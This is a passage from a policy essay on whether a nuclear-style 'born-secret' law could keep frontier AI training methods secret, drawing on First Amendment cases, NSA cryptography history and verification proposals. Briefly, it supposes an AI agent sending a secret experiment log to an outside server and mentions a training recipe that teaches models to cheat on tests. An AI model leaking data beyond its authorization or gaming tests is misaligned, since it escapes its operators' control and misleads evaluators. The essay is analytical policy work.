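The professor would be the hardest defendant for the government to beat, and she should win whether it seeks an injunction or prosecutes her after publication. Her paper is ordinary scientific speech, she has no contract with the government or with a laboratory, and she discovered the rule herself. To get an injunction, the government would need proof of harm that it almost certainly doesn't have. A prosecution after publication would avoid Stewart's test, but it would have to survive strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that she had reason to believe the paper would be used against the United States.

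The memo is speech too, but the company wants to use the rule, not publish it. Requiring the company to lock up the memo, limit access to certain employees and report break-ins would have little effect on public debate. A court might well see this as a regulation of security practices that affects speech only incidentally. The law would be more vulnerable if it barred the engineer from explaining the rule to a colleague without a security clearance, because it would then forbid a conversation that both people wanted to have. The company might not object if the law also kept its rivals from learning the method, but the engineer might, particularly if she wanted to warn the public that the method was unsafe.

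The programmer's case depends on what the government fears from the code. If the code is a finished tool that lets anyone do something dangerous at once, *Corley* would allow a fairly strong response. Mark and Scher list several decisions in which judges upheld controls on software because of what it did. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss an indictment for unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software. But code for ordering training texts does nothing dangerous by itself, and a person who runs it still needs an enormous number of chips to build a frontier model. The government would mostly worry that rival engineers would read the code and copy the idea. That would make the code much like the professor's paper, and under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Junger* the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the ban would actually reduce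 it.

### Could Congress repair the law?

Congress could make the law much easier to defend by requiring an official to designate each secret finding. The official would describe the finding in writing, explain the danger and notify the person who made it. Researchers would be free to publish until then. This would solve most of the notice problem, and a judge would have a specific claim of harm to examine. (The Energy Department already requires something similar when it decides that privately produced nuclear information is Restricted Data.)

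The drawback is that officials could designate only work they knew about. A researcher can post a paper the day she finishes it, so the notice might arrive after people had already read it. To prevent this, Congress could require researchers in a defined field to send their papers to an agency and wait briefly before publishing. That would be a licensing system, and the government would have to run it far better than it ran the encryption rules.

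In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out what such a system needs. The Ninth Circuit summarized the requirements in *Bernstein*:

- the restraint must last only for a short, fixed time;
- a court must be able to review it quickly;
- the censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed.

The encryption rules failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but could refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, because the licensing standard was whether an export was "consistent with" national security and foreign policy interests. Judges disagree about how far the third requirement applies outside film censorship. An AI agency could do better with, for example, fourteen days to decide,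 narrow written criteria and a duty to sue if it wanted to keep a paper secret for longer.

Even good procedures might not be enough. Brennan argued in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* did not apply. Courts had allowed brief restraints on films because obscenity is not protected speech, and somebody had to determine which films were obscene. A paper about training methods is protected from the start, so a quick hearing cannot by itself justify suppressing it. The government would still have to prove the harm, and in Brennan's view it would have to do so before imposing even the fourteen-day wait. A majority of today's justices might be less strict, but it would be hard to justify delaying every paper in a large field because a few are dangerous.

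Judicial review would also have to take place partly in secret, as it did in the *Progressive* case. White worried in 1971 that if judges could not describe the material they were ruling on, their decisions would be "of little guidance to other courts". Sealed rulings would also give researchers little guidance. Even after ten years, a new graduate student would not know what the law prohibited, though the agency's lawyers would know fairly well.

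A public-domain exemption is the simplest fix, since the government gains little by forbidding Americans to repeat what a foreign engineer can look up. The exemption should cover work published abroad, and Congress should say whether it also covers new combinations of public facts, a question Judge Warren avoided. It would narrow the law and prevent some pointless prosecutions, but it would not help the professor if only a laboratory's employees also knew the ordering rule.

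Congress could also exempt independent discovery, as trade secret law does. A company can sue an employee who takes its secret to a rival, but not a stranger who honestly works out the same thing. With that exemption, the AI law would mainly bind people who had accepted a duty of secrecy or stolen the information, and it would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

It would also no longer be a born-secret law, because anyone outside the laboratories could publish whatever they discovered. Designation alone would have nearly the same effect, since a finding would become secret only when an official said so. Only the compulsory wait would preserve some secrecy from birth. The professor's paper would be secret for its first fourteen days, after which the government would have to persuade a judge to keep it secret.

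## Can AI techniques be kept secret the way bomb designs were?

A born-secret law for AI could fail even if courts upheld it, if other people learned or rediscovered the methods it covered. The United States has kept many details of its bombs secret for decades, but it could probably keep a frontier training method secret only for months, because much of the field is public, many experiments cost little to run, and rival laboratories are close behind. Months of secrecy might still be useful, particularly to a country with more chips than its rivals.

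### How much is already public

As Mark and Scher point out, physicists had also worked out the foundations of the bomb in the open, over the decades before nuclear secrecy began. But the government and its contractors did most of the later engineering in secret, so Congress had a large body of unpublished work to protect in 1946.

AI researchers have published much of the engineering too. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, universities teach it, and companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released strong models along with papers on how they trained them. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call the spread of these methods since 2017 "rapid and irreversible." They expect any attempt to restrict the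 knowledge to fail.

They are plainly right about published methods, but a secrecy law would mainly cover discoveries too recent to be in any textbook, such as one a laboratory made last month. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if the leading groups neither publish nor leak, outsiders will learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. This is a fair reply, though it also suggests that the law would protect a fairly short lead.

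### Can dangerous uses be separated from ordinary ones?

A warhead design has little use except to build a warhead, whereas a better training method has many uses, both good and bad. The method that produces a better chemistry tutor would also produce a better assistant for a poisoner. Chessen and Martell make this contrast between a single-use bomb and a general-purpose technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a related argument that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

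Supporters of secrecy can reply that nobody has to separate the uses. A company can keep a training method secret and still sell access to the resulting model, as the big laboratories already do. The public can use an AI tutor without knowing how it was trained, whereas nobody outside the military gets anything from a secret warhead. That is true of customers, but academics who study training methods and small companies that build on published research would lose much more.

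### Fissile material and chips

A terrorist group with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so secrecy has never been the only barrier. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials in AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and very few companies can supply them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one kind of machine that TSMC needs.

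Making a discovery takes far fewer chips than using it to train a frontier model. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A university department could afford the roughly $250,000 that eight H100s cost in mid-2025, but could not make plutonium for that amount.

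However, Scher reports that many ideas work well on small models but poorly on large ones, and that some of the most important methods help by different amounts at different scales. A student with eight chips might therefore find a valuable method but be unable to show its value. But better methods reduce the number of chips a model needs, so chips become a weaker barrier every year.

The best reply from the law's supporters is that scarce computing power makes a secret method more valuable to whoever holds it. Suppose a method lets each chip do the work of one and a half. A laboratory with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 50,000 more, while the student with eight gains the equivalent of four. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough chips would also want the method, because it would partly offset American export controls. Secrecy would therefore protect the American lead in chips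 as well as in methods.

This is a strong argument, but a shortage of chips also gives the Chinese laboratory more reason to find the same savings itself. Chessen and Martell list more efficient use of chips among the ways China can make up for export controls.

### How fast others find the same thing

Secrecy worked in one case from wartime physics even though the other side ran the same experiment. Around 1940, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led an effort among scientists to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. In the history that Mark and Scher cite, probably the most important withheld paper reported how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water. They never obtained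 enough of it for key experiments.

Supporters of a born-secret law can reasonably argue that rediscovery is never certain, and that keeping one number unpublished may have mattered a great deal. But that secret held because the Germans made a mistake, and scientists kept it voluntarily, before any born-secret law existed. An AI researcher with roughly the right idea can usually test whether it improves a model, so a similar mistake would probably not last as long.

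The leading laboratories' models are close in ability, which also suggests that secrets don't last long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so all ten were within four or five months of the leader. The companies behind these models keep many of their methods from one another, so rivals must be rediscovering the methods, copying them, hiring people who know them or finding different ones that work as well, though the scores can't show which.

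AI systems may eventually do some of this rediscovery, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to make language models forget well-known computer science algorithms and then asked the models to rediscover them. The models failed on nearly half, and some of the successes may have been helped by incomplete forgetting. The models did best with algorithms that had a simple structure or central idea. If the same is true of training methods, a one-page rule for ordering training texts would be among the easiest secrets to rediscover, while a complicated recipe might stay secret longer. Newer models may also do better than the ones in this experiment.

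### Know-how

Some knowledge is hard to write down. Building a bomb takes practical skills, such as shaping plutonium, that people learn by working with those who already have them. Frontier AI also takes experience, for instance to notice early that an expensive training run is going wrong. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

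This partly supports the case for secrecy, because a leaked paper is less useful to a foreign laboratory that has none of these people, and the government would have relatively few people to watch. But it is more an argument for keeping experienced staff in the country and away from rivals than for stopping a professor from publishing. Engineers also write much of their know-how into software, which a rival can copy and run without the engineers' skill.

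AI research agents could weaken this barrier much further. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. The know-how would then be in a file of model weights, which a thief could copy, unlike a bomb builder's experience.

### Drafting the definition

Suppose Congress copied the nuclear definition and made secret "all data concerning the design or training of frontier AI systems", except what officials had declassified. This would cover any account of how the transformer works, because today's language models are built on that published architecture. Like the nuclear definition, it would have no exception for public knowledge. Unless officials declassified the transformer and every other published method on the day the law took effect, much of the material in ordinary university lectures on AI would be secret.

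The law is meant for things like an unpublished recipe for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training rewards it for good results. Suppose a laboratory has made its models much better at programming by finding out which tasks to set and how to score them. The definition covers that recipe, as its supporters would want, but it also covers the electricity bill for the training run and an engineer's note that the recipe teaches models to cheat on tests. The public has a good reason to know about the cheating, and the note might not help anyone build a model.

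A student's new optimizer is harder to classify. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and the same one might train a chatbot or a weather model. The student would probably test hers on something small, such as a program that reads handwritten numbers. If the law covers anything that could help train a frontier system, her optimizer is secret from creation, and so is much neural network research. If the law covers only the methods that frontier laboratories use, her optimizer becomes secret when one of them adopts it, perhaps a year after she posted it online.

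AI agents raise a different problem because they can create secrets without anyone knowing. Suppose an agent runs experiments overnight and records in a log that a small change to the training schedule cuts computing by a tenth. The born-secret rule applies whoever the creator is, so the log is presumably secret before any person has read it. If the agent then sends the log to an outside server, it has leaked a secret that nobody at the company knew existed, and criminal penalties that depend on a person's intent or knowledge would be very hard to apply. A company with thousands of agents would have to guard all of their logs as if they were classified.

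#### A narrower version

A secrecy law could borrow narrower wording from Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That article covers a better general-purpose training method only if it significantly increases capability or dramatically reduces the computing needed, and it excludes work on particular applications.

This works much better for the easy cases. The published transformer is no longer an improvement on current methods, so professors can keep teaching it. The electricity bill and the note about cheating aren't covered either. The reinforcement-learning recipe is still covered if it makes models more capable in general, though the laboratory might argue that programming is just one application.

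Under the narrower wording, an official would very likely have let the transformer through in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which sounds like the sort of application that Article VIII does not restrict. The transformer turned out to be worth about two years of ordinary progress and became the basis of the field.

The student's optimizer shows a different weakness, which is that wording narrow enough to permit students' work also permits much of the steady progress the treaty is meant to stop. If her optimizer reduces the computing needed by a third, she could probably publish it, because that is hardly dramatic in a field where the amount needed falls by about two-thirds every year. But twelve such savings together would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 130, enough to take a training run from the treaty's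 upper limit to below the point where it needs approval.

The agent's log might well fall outside the narrower law, because a saving of a tenth is small. A person or another program would still have to read all the logs to find the few that mattered. An office like the treaty's Research Controls division could settle hard cases, but the law would then leave more to the judgment of the officials who apply it.

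### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Suppose the efficiency of AI training grows by a factor of *g* each year, and secrecy keeps a laboratory's methods *t* years ahead of a rival's. The rival then needs *gᵗ* times as much computing power to train an equally capable model. This formula assumes that efficiency grows steadily, that both laboratories improve at the same rate, and that the methods would work equally well for both.

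Estimates of *g* vary widely. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI automation, collects older estimates in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 8 to 16 months, which corresponds to a *g* of 1.7 to 2.8. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. Ho and colleagues estimated *g* directly in December 2025 and got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they consider these estimates unreliable.

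The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough substitute for *t*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The table shows how much extra computing a rival would need, and includes a two-year lead for comparison.

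| Yearly growth in efficiency (*g*) | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 9 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 3.8 times | 100 times |

Under the middle estimate, a rival four months behind needs about 44 percent more computing to match the leading laboratory. If the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, the rival has to spend about $1.44 billion. A large company or a government could pay that if it could get the chips. A two-year lead would be much harder to overcome, since the rival would need nine times the computing.

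The open-weight lag is an imperfect measure of a lead in methods. Some of the lag probably comes from chips and data, which makes the lead look longer than it is. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, which has the opposite effect. The newsletter Interconnects adds that common comparisons run models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

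Laboratories already keep secrets, so the law should also get credit only for the time it adds. If it stretched the lead from four months to a year, the extra eight months would be worth about a factor of two when *g* is 3. But secrecy could also slow research at home. If American progress fell from a factor of 3 a year to 2.5 while rivals stayed at 3, that gain would disappear in about four years.

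But averages may understate the value of a single major discovery such as the transformer. Scher and colleagues note that today's models learn far less efficiently from data than people do, so other savings of that size may remain to be found. A country that kept one of them secret for even a year would gain much more than the table suggests, provided officials recognized its importance.

### Catching violators

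A leak is easy to detect once somebody posts a secret method online, but by then it is too late. Detecting an engineer who explains the method to a friend at a rival laboratory is much harder, because algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Security clearances don't solve this problem. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after top secret military documents appeared on the chat platform Discord in 2023.

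In his June 2026 paper, Scher considers how countries could verify a ban on the research itself, which is even harder because a researcher can break such a ban alone, without telling anyone. He lists 28 possible measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find hidden projects. Informants might receive rewards, or asylum for themselves and their families. He cites as a model the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

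For known companies, he favors automated tools that search code for forbidden work and monitor what AI models are helping people do. He also proposes full-time auditors, as does the draft treaty, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent because it has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. His proposal to review research before publication, for which he cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, would directly suit a secrecy law.

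Inspectors could also examine the code for large training runs and look for methods nobody had used before. A hidden team might discover a new method on a small cluster, but it would probably need a large, monitored data center to get the full benefit, where inspectors could catch it. This approach doesn't require finding the team, but inspectors would have to know every method already in use, including the secret ones, and a file of those would be an excellent target for spies.

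Scher expects secret data centers to be the hardest problem, since inspectors can only check chips they know about. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. The problem would get worse if AI systems did the research, since copies of a small model could run on consumer hardware. Scher's other measures include polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening, and signed promises from employees, which would not stop a highly competent cheat.

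Even imperfect detection could have an effect. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. That seems plausible for a ban, because few investors would fund an illegal product. A born-secret law would reduce effort much less, because companies could continue the research as long as they kept the results secret.

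Scher also warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or excessive surveillance, and he is unsure how well countries could verify a ban.

### Developers abroad

An American secrecy law would not bind foreign developers working abroad, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The data behind Epoch AI's May comparison include open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released the previous August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the newer Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

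If a Chinese laboratory discovered the ordering rule and posted it, anyone could read it, but an American professor who had found it a month earlier might still have to keep her paper secret until officials declassified the finding. The same problem can arise with nuclear secrets, which officials keep classified even after an unauthorized disclosure. It would happen much more often in AI, because foreign companies regularly publish strong models and their methods.

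Supporters can reply that the law could keep American discoveries from a Chinese laboratory without binding that laboratory. This is true as long as Americans make the discovery first and nobody in China makes it soon afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act didn't bind Soviet physicists either, but scarce nuclear material also slowed other countries down. To slow them down in AI, American officials would have to rely on chip controls.

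A domestic law would do very little to stop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that refused to join, and let members disrupt a dangerous project with sanctions and eventually more forceful measures. A born-secret law that applied only to Americans would do none of this, and might only change which country made the discovery.

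## What happened when secrecy law reached private researchers before?

American officials have tried several times since 1945 to keep private research secret, and they have had more success with companies than with academics. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted legal control over some university research on cryptography, but it ended up asking researchers to show it their papers voluntarily. Nuclear officials imposed secrecy on at least three private projects, and the companies mostly complied.

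### A warning to cryptographers

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, was largely government work until the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began to need protection for the data they sent between computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography. In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt those messages. Two strangers can therefore write to each other in secret without meeting first to agree on a key. This was useful for banks, and it would be just as useful for foreign governments whose messages the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to read.

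The NSA's legal position was weak, and some of its staff seem to have known it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reconstructs the dispute from letters, memos and testimony. In 1975 a researcher who worked with the NSA told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that no other agency could legally pay for work on cryptography. Neither the foundation's lawyers nor the NSA's could find such a law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over the field. The foundation's staff had already checked and knew of no directive that covered research. One of the visitors later said that they would have to get a law passed.

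In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published some of the new work. He warned that researchers who discussed cryptography could face prosecution under the export laws. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the society, but the researchers didn't know that then. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers in place of his graduate students because a Stanford lawyer was worried about the students' legal position, but the government prosecuted nobody.

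### The 1978 secrecy orders

The NSA's one real power over private inventors was to request secrecy orders on their patent applications. In April 1978 it used this power against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who had invented a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers. It also obtained an order against four inventors led by Carl Nicolai, who had designed a scrambler for radio conversations.

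The NSA gave up both orders after bad publicity. Its director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, said the Davida order was a bureaucratic mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. The House Committee on Government Operations rejected this excuse because the Invention Secrecy Act makes the head of the agency responsible for the decision. By March 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force. Six covered inventions more than 40 years old, and the seventh dated from 1967.

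The Nicolai order is more worrying, because Inman had approved it himself. His senior reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler should be secret, and he told the journal Science that when there was uncertainty, "we should err on the side of national security." The Energy Department's current rule for nuclear information is the opposite, and forbids officials to classify it if they still have significant doubt. An agency whose main job is intelligence will tend to resolve doubts as Inman did, which is a good reason for a secrecy law to specify what happens when the experts disagree.

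Inman also thought that Davida's supporters were wrong to complain about academic freedom. He said that a secrecy order would not have come up if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. He was right that the law didn't provide for secrecy orders on journal articles, and he wanted to close that gap.

### The Justice Department's opinion

U.S. export rules required a license to export technical data about cryptographic devices, and officials could treat publication as export because foreigners can read American journals. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the President's science adviser, Frank Press, that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians. But the office thought the government might lawfully require researchers to submit papers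 for review before publication if the law had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

A few months later, a federal appeals court considered the same rules in a case about rocket and missile parts. It read them as covering only technical data significantly related to particular items on the government's munitions list. The Justice Department's lawyers thought this narrow reading helped with blueprints for military equipment but did not settle what the government could do about cryptographic ideas.

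Very few researchers knew about the opinion, because the government kept it to itself until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980. In the meantime the regulations stayed in force, and a cautious professor would have had to assume that they applied as written. Inman told the subcommittee that the opinion did not bind the NSA, and that people hire lawyers "to give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken." His own lawyers disagreed with the Justice Department.

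Officials also applied such rules outside cryptography. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organizers of a California conference on bubble memories, a new kind of computer storage, withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The Chinese scientists were already on their way, and the department let them in on condition that the speakers stuck to published material or general trends and that every foreign scientist promised not to pass on anything unpublished to people from the Eastern bloc. Less than a month earlier, the department had told Congress that technical data in public sources probably did only minor harm, because companies and the government already protected the most important details and reading about a technology is a poor way to acquire it.

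### How close was Inman's idea to the Atomic Energy Act?

In October 1978 Inman gave Science the first press interview by any NSA director. According to the journal, he indicated that the NSA wanted authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear research. The minutes of a May 1980 meeting record that the NSA wanted to explore "some system analogous to that provided in the Atomic Energy Act", which would apply whether or not the government had paid for the work. Both are other people's summaries of the agency's position, but they agree, which leaves little doubt that the Act was the model.

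The details that Inman proposed were much milder than the Act. In a speech in January 1979, he said that any restriction on publishing in the United States should meet several conditions:

- it should apply only to a "central core" of information likely to do discernible harm to national security;
- the criteria should be as clear as secrecy allowed;
- the government should bear the burden of proof and have to get a court's approval;
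- anyone who lost money because of the restriction should receive full and prompt compensation.

The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on a subject and lets officials release what is harmless. Inman would have started with a small set of dangerous findings and made the government defend its decisions before a judge, perhaps in a special court. Reason's *Data Privacy*, a critical magazine article, claimed that the NSA wanted the power to classify the results of any cryptographic research. This claim goes further than Inman's speech, though an agency that started with a small "central core" might well have enlarged it.

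Inman wanted the power for two main reasons. He feared that academics might find the weaknesses that let the NSA read foreign messages, and that foreign governments would then fix those weaknesses. Academics might also independently discover the principles behind American ciphers, which would help other countries attack those ciphers. A lecture slide from MIT CSAIL quotes him warning in 1979 that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence. He told the House subcommittee that another committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information because of publication, but he could not describe them in public.

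These concerns were serious, and it would be unfair to dismiss them because he couldn't give examples, but outsiders had no way to check them. Ben Bagdikian, who had worked on the Pentagon Papers case for the Washington Post, described a secrecy claim that someone did check. In 1971 the government gave a judge its worst example of a dangerous secret, inside several sealed envelopes. It was a decoded North Vietnamese naval message that the NSA's director at the time had sent over. A Post reporter then found the same message in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had published in 1968.

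Hellman thought Inman had weighed the risks wrongly, because the United States used computers more than any other country and so had the most to lose from weak encryption. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted, and he thought the share was falling fast. If so, the agency would gain little by holding back public cryptography, while American businesses would remain exposed to foreign spies and organized crime. Kahn had no access to the NSA's records, so his estimate is doubtful, but Hellman's argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

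### Voluntary review

Congress did not pass a law like the one Inman described, and he came to favor a voluntary system. In March 1980 he told the House subcommittee that it would be extraordinarily difficult to police ideas, and that he didn't think regulation could work unless the people it covered had agreed to it.

By then the American Council on Education had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, with money from the National Science Foundation. Its members included Davida, representatives of the main mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's university when the secrecy order arrived.

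The NSA asked the group to accept provisionally, and on faith, that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 the members voted 7 to 1 to work out a system of prior restraint before deciding whether they wanted one. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that in mid-September the public members still did not have copies of the Justice Department's opinion, the government's best analysis of whether it could restrain publication.

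A draft from that autumn was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors and journals would send relevant papers to the NSA, which would have to review them within strict time limits. If the agency and an author disagreed, five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The director would appoint two of them and the President's science adviser three. In 1981 the group recommended a fully voluntary system instead. Davida dissented because he opposed even voluntary review.

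The system lasted about a decade. The number of papers the NSA reviewed is uncertain, as is the number of authors who changed or withdrew their work at its request, so it is hard to judge how much the reviews kept secret. They don't seem to have slowed the field much. Researchers started a regular cryptography conference in 1981 and founded an international association the next year. The system broke down as the field expanded and businesses found more uses for encryption. Officials then relied on export licensing, which led to the lawsuits of the 1990s.

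The NSA could also influence research through funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the best-known public-key system, that it would not pay for parts of his latest project. Inman telephoned the next day to say that the NSA wanted to pay for them instead. Adleman refused because he feared for his funding if the agency decided to classify the work. The foundation's previous director had suggested in 1978 that the NSA support unclassified university research. Such support is a reasonable way for an agency to learn about a field, but it becomes a problem when researchers have no other source of money.

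#### Did the government already know?

Inman told the House subcommittee that none of the ideas coming out of public cryptography were new, because the government or its collaborators had examined them years earlier. The committee observed that this would be almost impossible to verify. His claim gained support in 1997, when the British government revealed that mathematicians at its code-breaking agency had secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. In 1973 one of them, Clifford Cocks, found essentially the same system that Adleman and his colleagues found about four years later.

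This is probably the best historical evidence on how long a mathematical secret can last. The British kept theirs very well, and there is no sign that it leaked to the Americans, who worked it out themselves without special equipment or access to secret documents.

### What the House committee recommended

In December 1980, after nine months of work by a subcommittee, the House Committee on Government Operations approved a study of the government's power to classify, restrict or claim private ideas. The committee found no evidence that cryptographic ideas were born classified, but warned that regulations or agreements might make them so if Congress did nothing. It also thought the intelligence agencies' efforts to restrict public cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity."

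On cryptography, the committee mostly urged agencies to stop stretching their powers. It wanted the State Department to rewrite the export rules to meet the Justice Department's objections, and the National Science Foundation to refuse to let the NSA involve itself in the foundation's cryptography programs on national security grounds. It recommended that the NSA's director decide personally on each secrecy order. It also wanted the NSA to give up its attitude that the less anyone published about cryptography, the better. Authors often showed the agency their manuscripts voluntarily, and it risked losing their goodwill if it objected to everything without saying why.

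The committee was equally critical of secrecy orders on patents. It found that no court had ever reviewed whether a particular order was appropriate, and that inventors' right to compensation was "more illusory than real." The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested. It had settled three before they went to court and five during litigation, and rejected ten. Some inventors may not have filed claims because they had lost nothing, particularly if they worked for military contractors, but the difficulty of proving a loss probably deterred others.

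One of the committee's examples suggests how differently officials can treat similar inventions. During the Second World War the Navy had a paint that kept ships' hulls clean for up to 18 months. A Navy lawyer later testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it would deserve a secrecy order because it told "the complete story." Years later the Navy developed another paint that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It patented this one openly and licensed it to 24 users. (The lawyer's distinction between the barrel and the recipe is much like the one between selling access to an AI model and publishing how to train it.)

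The committee made no recommendation on the born-secret rule. A settlement in the *Progressive* case had released about 95 percent of the secret court papers in September 1980, but the committee had not received them by its deadline, so it described the history of Restricted Data and promised its findings in a later report. The study therefore gives much better guidance on cryptography than on nuclear secrecy.

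### Private nuclear research

Three companies or groups of companies had a quite different experience. They worked on subjects the Atomic Energy Act clearly covered, and they needed the government's cooperation to make any money.

#### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms move outward. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than the enormous gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s, so American officials began to classify centrifuge research in 1960. Several American companies then did centrifuge research at their own expense under the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. In 1967 the Commission ended this private work because it feared the technology would help other countries build bombs.

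The companies lost the chance to develop their uranium centrifuges independently, but they could use their skills elsewhere. Electro-Nucleonics, for example, made centrifuges for purifying vaccines.

Centrifuge technology spread despite the secrecy, though not through the American companies. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt his design at the University of Virginia, described it in an unclassified report in 1960, and then returned to Europe to continue his work. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, took European centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which based its enrichment program on them. Closing the private American projects may have prevented other leaks, but it could not have prevented Khan's.

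#### KMS

KMS Industries, of Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to produce energy by firing lasers at pellets of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fused. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, took up the idea around 1969 with the physicist Keith Brueckner, and the company applied for patents. The Atomic Energy Commission objected because the physics was close to that of the hydrogen bomb. Brueckner had also consulted for the Commission, so it was hard to tell how independent his ideas were of government secrets.

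In 1971 the two sides agreed that KMS could continue under the Commission's security rules, but with its own money. The company and its private partners paid for research whose results they could not freely publish. In May 1974 KMS detected neutrons from fusion in a pellet that its laser had compressed, probably before any government laboratory had done so. But the work was extremely expensive, and a commercial power plant was still far off. Siegel died in 1975 after collapsing while testifying to Congress, and the company came to depend on government contracts.

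The Commission itself soon released the basic idea. In 1972 scientists at the government's Livermore laboratory published a paper on compressing fuel with lasers, while officials kept many details of the pellets classified. So the company had to obey secrecy rules while its government rivals could announce the concept.

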